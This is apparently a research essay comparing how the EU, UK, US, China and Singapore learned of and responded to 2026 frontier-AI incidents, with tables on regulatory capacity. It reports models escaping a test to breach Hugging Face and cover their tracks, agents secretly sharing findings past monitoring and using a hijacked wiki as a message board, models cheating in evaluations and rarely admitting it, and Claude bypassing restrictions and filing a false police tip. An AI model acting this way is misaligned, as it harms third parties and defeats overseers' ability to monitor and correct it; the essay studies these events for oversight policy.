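Singapore's prime minister proposed his incident-reporting pilot after a summer in which governments had mostly relied on AI companies to report what their own models had done. Three events in 2026 make it possible to compare the five jurisdictions directly. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

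The five governments started from different positions. Both companies are American, and neither offers its models in mainland China, so the Chinese internet regulator's power to approve public chatbots was irrelevant to all three events. China's response is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an accident at a Chinese developer.

### Access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos, so governments did not need a tip-off to learn about it. Getting access to test it was harder. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, and the company was free to exclude governments.

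The European Commission made slow progress with Anthropic. On 11 May its spokesperson said that officials had met the company four or five times but had not yet discussed access (Landauro 2026, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*). OpenAI was more forthcoming. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find weaknesses in software, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The week before, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but it is unknown whether the AI Office ever tested the model.

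The Commission's position was weak largely because it could not compel developers until 2 August. Officials also prepared a plan on cybersecurity and AI. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, said it "provides a blueprint to organize access to the models", according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

Britain's AI Security Institute probably had access to Mythos, since Anthropic already let it test models before release, but it had no legal right to demand it. American officials, who did not have to rely on voluntary cooperation, temporarily restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep the companies' technology from adversaries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

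Singapore's government told its Parliament in May that it could not test Mythos. China's minister of state security publicly warned about the model in September, though it is unknown whether any Chinese agency had examined it.

Access seems to have depended more on security ties and bargaining power than on early policy. Singapore's officials had spent years developing AI tests but had no model to run them on. American officials could restrict Mythos with export controls, which were not based on earlier work on civil rights.

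### Who knew about the July breach?

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models were being tested on their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers.

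The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI reportedly did not know what had happened until Hugging Face published its account, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, which cites Reuters. Investigators later counted roughly 700 agents, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*.

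Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August. Copies of the models had been sharing discoveries with one another, and the company's monitoring had missed this for about two months. A government that depends on developers' reports can't learn about what the developer has missed.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. By then, European politicians were already complaining about how they had learned of the Hugging Face breach. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, by 高 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, objected that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a trade association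 for small technology firms as saying that "Europe's response to it has been silence".

Commission officials gave a different account, telling reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both accounts can be true, since the Commission may not have told Parliament what it heard. But the Commission probably had little advance notice. If OpenAI realised what had happened only on 16 July and went public on 21 July, it could have told the Commission about its role at most five days before everyone else. Benifei was right on the larger point that no EU body had discovered the incident itself.

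Britain's AI Security Institute had seen similar behaviour itself. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed that a model it was examining had tried to hack the institute's testing systems. It did not name the developer and reported no damage. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* adds that every frontier model in the institute's latest evaluations had tried to cheat, and that the models rarely admitted it when asked. It is unknown when OpenAI told the British government about Hugging Face, or whether it did so before its public statement.

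The Information Commissioner's Office, which had regulated AI in Britain since before ChatGPT, said on 3 August that it was monitoring developments closely and in regular contact with both companies. It announced no investigation. In the same report, Muvija M noted that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public.

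The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It is not known when federal officials first learned that OpenAI was responsible. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory disclosure of such incidents. The administration had finalised voluntary cybersecurity tests by early August. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) mentions a report that the administration might consider an independent regulator for AI models.

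It is also unknown when Chinese and Singaporean officials first heard of the breach, or from whom. China's cybersecurity standards committee mentioned such escapes in its framework in September. Singapore's known response, the proposed reporting pilot, came in October.

### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act generally exempts testing before release. Küsters argues that its reporting duty likewise covers only models already on sale, so companies had no clear way to tell the AI Office about the most serious AI security incident so far. He notes that aviation authorities solved a similar problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

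Lawyers and officials have several ways around the exemption. The simplest is to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents (European DIGITAL SME Alliance, *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*). The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how this applies to a model that leaves a supposedly closed test by itself, and that politicians and lawyers were debating whether to amend the Act.

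*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. For example, the simplest argument for applying the Act would not cover an escape that involved only unreleased models.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI formally notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. The reporting duty had existed since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet fine companies for ignoring it.

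In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law were written specifically for frontier models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines these laws, which all define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of these harms had occurred.

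The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably met the condition about testing, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception. It was less clear that the models had deceived anyone, as they may just have used every available means to solve the task. Greater catastrophic risk was hardest to establish, because the breach injured nobody and cost little. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably did not require a report.

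Only California's law was certainly in force in July. We don't know whether OpenAI filed a report there, and it is hard to find out because the state exempts such reports from its public records law. Even if a report was compulsory, it would have needed little more than a date and a short summary.

The contrast fits poorly with the view that early framing hindered governments. California's legislators focused on catastrophe from the start, yet they set a threshold that an escaped model might not meet. The EU received a formal notification under a law that first dealt with product safety and hiring software. The law's 2021 draft already required reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, and negotiators later used the same term for frontier models.

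*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. They were also the two jurisdictions with an AI law or bill in progress before ChatGPT. This supports the head-start view, though it is better evidence that legislating early helps than that starting with any particular subject does.

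### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent its first compulsory requests for information in late August, after incidents involving models from Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

Two more OpenAI incidents came to light in September. The company's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board, which stayed secret for weeks, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and it stayed secret* (2026). Independent security researchers then revealed that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit.

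OpenAI formally reported neither incident to the AI Office. Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act's vague wording makes easy. The reporting duty therefore produced a report on an attack that was already public, but not on these two incidents, which were not yet public.

Benifei now wanted the AI Office to test models itself instead of relying on "corporate self-reporting". On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that officials had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

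OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), officials judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The German news agency dpa-AFX made the requests public on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked for information on reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions show how much the regulator still did not know in the autumn about events in the spring and summer.

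By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemption. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it had not fined either company. It is unknown whether the Commission had examined any of the models involved.

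Several factors could explain this pace. The questions were technically difficult, the safety unit was small, and lawyers disputed whether the Act applied at all. Soares also describes pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Under such pressure, even officials with ample legal power may hesitate to use it.

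### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

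In one case in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the incident. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Little is known about how the five governments responded. It is unclear when the federal agencies learned that Claude had acted on their websites, or whether they responded. The Commission's demands to Anthropic became public on the same day as the report, but news coverage connected them with the summer's hacks. British ministers announced their plans for AI incidents three days later, with no known link to the report. Responses in China and Singapore are unknown.

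A false tip that nobody acted on probably falls below the reporting thresholds in the European and American laws. Yet small failures like this may be the best warning that a developer's controls don't work. Singapore's pilot and the British reporting plans might eventually catch them, but neither was in place when Anthropic published its report.

### The five components of capacity

The table compares what the incidents revealed about each jurisdiction and includes earlier findings where relevant. "Unknown" marks a gap in the evidence, so officials may have known or done much more than the table shows.

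| | Legal power | Technical skill | Money | Information | Independence and durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Can compel answers, evaluate models and fine companies since August; scope over tests disputed | Specialist unit; own tests of the models unknown | Small; 38 extra posts depend on the 2027 budget | Companies briefed officials on the July incidents; no formal report of two others | Based in statute; under pressure from Washington |
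| UK | Cannot compel developers to report or give access | Strong; institute's own tests revealed cheating and an attempted hack | Largest known budget for a testing institute | Access by consent; date it learned of the breach unknown | No statute, but published unwelcome findings |
| US | Restricted models through export controls; no general federal duty to report | Skilled testers; much work classified | Small for the civilian centre; security agencies' spending unknown | Monitoring the breach by 23 July; first notice unknown | Weak for the civilian centre, which lost two directors |
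| China | Strong over public services at home; irrelevant to these models | Strong in some research institutes; regulators' own tests unknown | Unknown | Source and date of first notice unknown | Little room for public criticism; otherwise unknown |
| Singapore | Cannot compel frontier developers to report or give access | Experienced with applications and agents | Modest; share for frontier models unknown | No access to Mythos in May; first notice of the breach unknown | No known case of an unwelcome finding about a developer |

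The British institute could discover dangerous behaviour without relying on companies to disclose it, but could not make them explain it. The AI Office could demand an explanation, but seems to have relied on companies, journalists and outside researchers to find the behaviour. American officials could both find it and demand an explanation, but these abilities were spread across agencies that did not follow a public standard.

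### How the three predictions fared

Only the EU had a law specific to AI under which national-level officials could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. This counts against the hindrance view, which predicts that the EU's detailed early rules for hiring tools and other uses would slow its response to frontier models. The exemption for testing, a legacy of product law, fits the view better. Officials also heard of severe incidents late and from companies or the press, as the view predicts, but this was partly a result of OpenAI's own poor monitoring and would probably have happened under almost any framing.

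On the head-start view, existing reporting duties should have given early warning. In the Hugging Face case they may have given the Commission a few days' warning, but in the German wiki and RubyGems cases they produced no formal report. Singapore's long experience of testing did not get it access to Mythos, and Britain's data protection regulator had regular contact with both companies but played no visible part in uncovering the incidents. The view does get some unexpected support from the Digital Services Act, a law that mostly concerns online content. In early September the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act, which gave officials a second set of powers over OpenAI.

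Causes outside the first framing best explain which jurisdictions could see or stop a model. The United States had the developers, Britain had close security ties with Washington, and Singapore had less of both. These causes explain legal power less well, because the EU has few leading developers but still acquired more formal authority over OpenAI's safety practices than any US federal agency has.

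### Testing the rival explanations

Researchers can sometimes tell competing explanations apart by comparing two cases that are alike in most respects. These are the most useful pairs among the five systems, along with one that doesn't help.

| Pair | Roughly alike in | Different result | What clouds the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | Early concern with discrimination; few leading developers | The EU can compel developers | The EU has a much larger market |
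| UK and US | Early concern with discrimination; voluntary testing institutes founded in the same week | The British institute has been more stable | The US has the developers and stronger security agencies |
| EU and Singapore | Early concern with trustworthy AI; no leading American developer based there | The EU can compel developers | Singapore is far smaller |
| UK and Singapore | Voluntary approach to frontier models | Britain gets better access | Britain has closer ties with Washington |
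| US and China | Home to leading developers | China checks public services before launch | First framing and political system both differ |

**Where developers are based** explains a government's bargaining power better than it explains its laws. It fits the American government's ability to delay a release, but not the difference between Britain and the EU. If anything, Britain had the stronger connection to a leading laboratory, because DeepMind is in London. The EU and Singapore both depended on companies based elsewhere, but only the EU could compel them to answer.

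An institution's budget explains its technical skill much better than it explains its legal power. Britain's institute has more money than the American centre or the AI Office and the best public record of testing, but it has no legal right to demand documents. The comparison with the United States is less certain than it looks because American security agencies' work and spending on frontier models are largely secret.

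It is almost impossible to test with these five systems whether the type of government explains the response. China is the only one run by a communist party and the only one that first framed AI harm mainly as a problem of online content, so the effects of its political system cannot be separated from those of its first framing. The other four differ so much from one another, however, that a contrast between democracies and China leaves most of the variation unexplained. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, does not fit neatly into either group.

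A change of government disrupted the American institute but not the British one. The two countries had similar first framings under the coding used here, so the attitudes of the incoming politicians explain the difference better than framing does. Legal form also mattered. The European Commission that took office in December 2024 inherited a statute that it could not cancel by decree.

The best evidence that the timing of legislation matters is the comparison between the EU, which had a bill to amend when ChatGPT appeared, and Britain, which did not. But market size could also explain the difference between them. California also complicates the argument, because it passed a law on frontier models in 2025 without building on an AI bill from before ChatGPT. An early bill evidently helps, but a legislature can manage without one if it has enough support and strong leverage over the companies.

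### Why five cases are not enough

There are six possible explanations, first framing and its five rivals. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 64 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. A clean test would need two cases that differed in only one of the six respects, and none of the ten possible pairs comes close.

The mixed framings make this worse. For example, a researcher could reasonably code the United States under national security instead of civil rights. Britain and the United States would then have different first framings, and that difference might explain the American centre's troubles. The conclusion can't be very firm when it depends on this disputed label.

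The five cases are also not independent. Washington briefly interfered with Britain's access to models, and its pressure may have influenced how quickly Brussels acted. OpenAI's public account in July gave every government much of the same information at once. Treating the five responses as separate experiments would therefore overstate the amount of evidence.

These cases can support narrower causal claims where the steps can be traced. The AI Act's exemption, which fits a law designed around products on the market, gave lawyers a reason to question the Commission's authority over an accident during testing. It is much harder to say how quickly the Commission would have acted without the exemption.

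### A stronger comparison

American states would be a better sample in several ways. They share a federal government, a national market and the same developers, so foreign policy and language explain less of the difference between them. Researchers could apply the rule for identifying first framings to all 50. Two people would separately code each state's first framing without looking at what the state did afterwards, and publish their disagreements. Others would then record whether the state imposed a duty on frontier developers, whether it funded enforcement, and whether it learned of each 2026 incident from a company or the news.

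Illinois shows why this research could be worthwhile. Its 2019 law on AI in video job interviews was one of the first American statutes on AI, and the state now also has a law on frontier models. California and New York shared this early concern with everyday harms, and it evidently did not stop any of the three states from legislating on catastrophic risk. But Democrats led all three, so researchers would need to account for party as well as wealth, the presence of developers and earlier technology laws.

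Small numbers would still be a problem. Suppose that ten of the 50 states had begun with discrimination and that three states later passed frontier laws. If framing made no difference, the chance that all three would come from the ten is

(10 × 9 × 8) / (50 × 49 × 48) = 0.6%.

The chance that at least two would do so is about 10%, so the result is not strong evidence. Arnold and Llerena found that the three laws use identical definitions, which weakens the sample further because legislators were evidently copying from one another or from a shared source. Researchers could learn more from the states by also studying failed bills and close committee votes, as Capoccia's work on near misses suggests.

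Including more countries would help answer questions that comparing American states can't, such as the effect of having no developer nearby. Australia would be an obvious addition. According to coverage linked in Woollacott (2026), *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI agents had breached Australia's Medicare systems, and the prime minister complained that the company took too long to say so. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Brazil would add other combinations of market size, early policy and political system.

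Researchers could also prepare for the next incident by deciding in advance what to record for each government: when officials learned of the incident, who told them, whether they could examine the model and which powers they used. Companies and security agencies may refuse to give the dates, but legislators can ask for them, as Singapore's MPs asked about access to Mythos.
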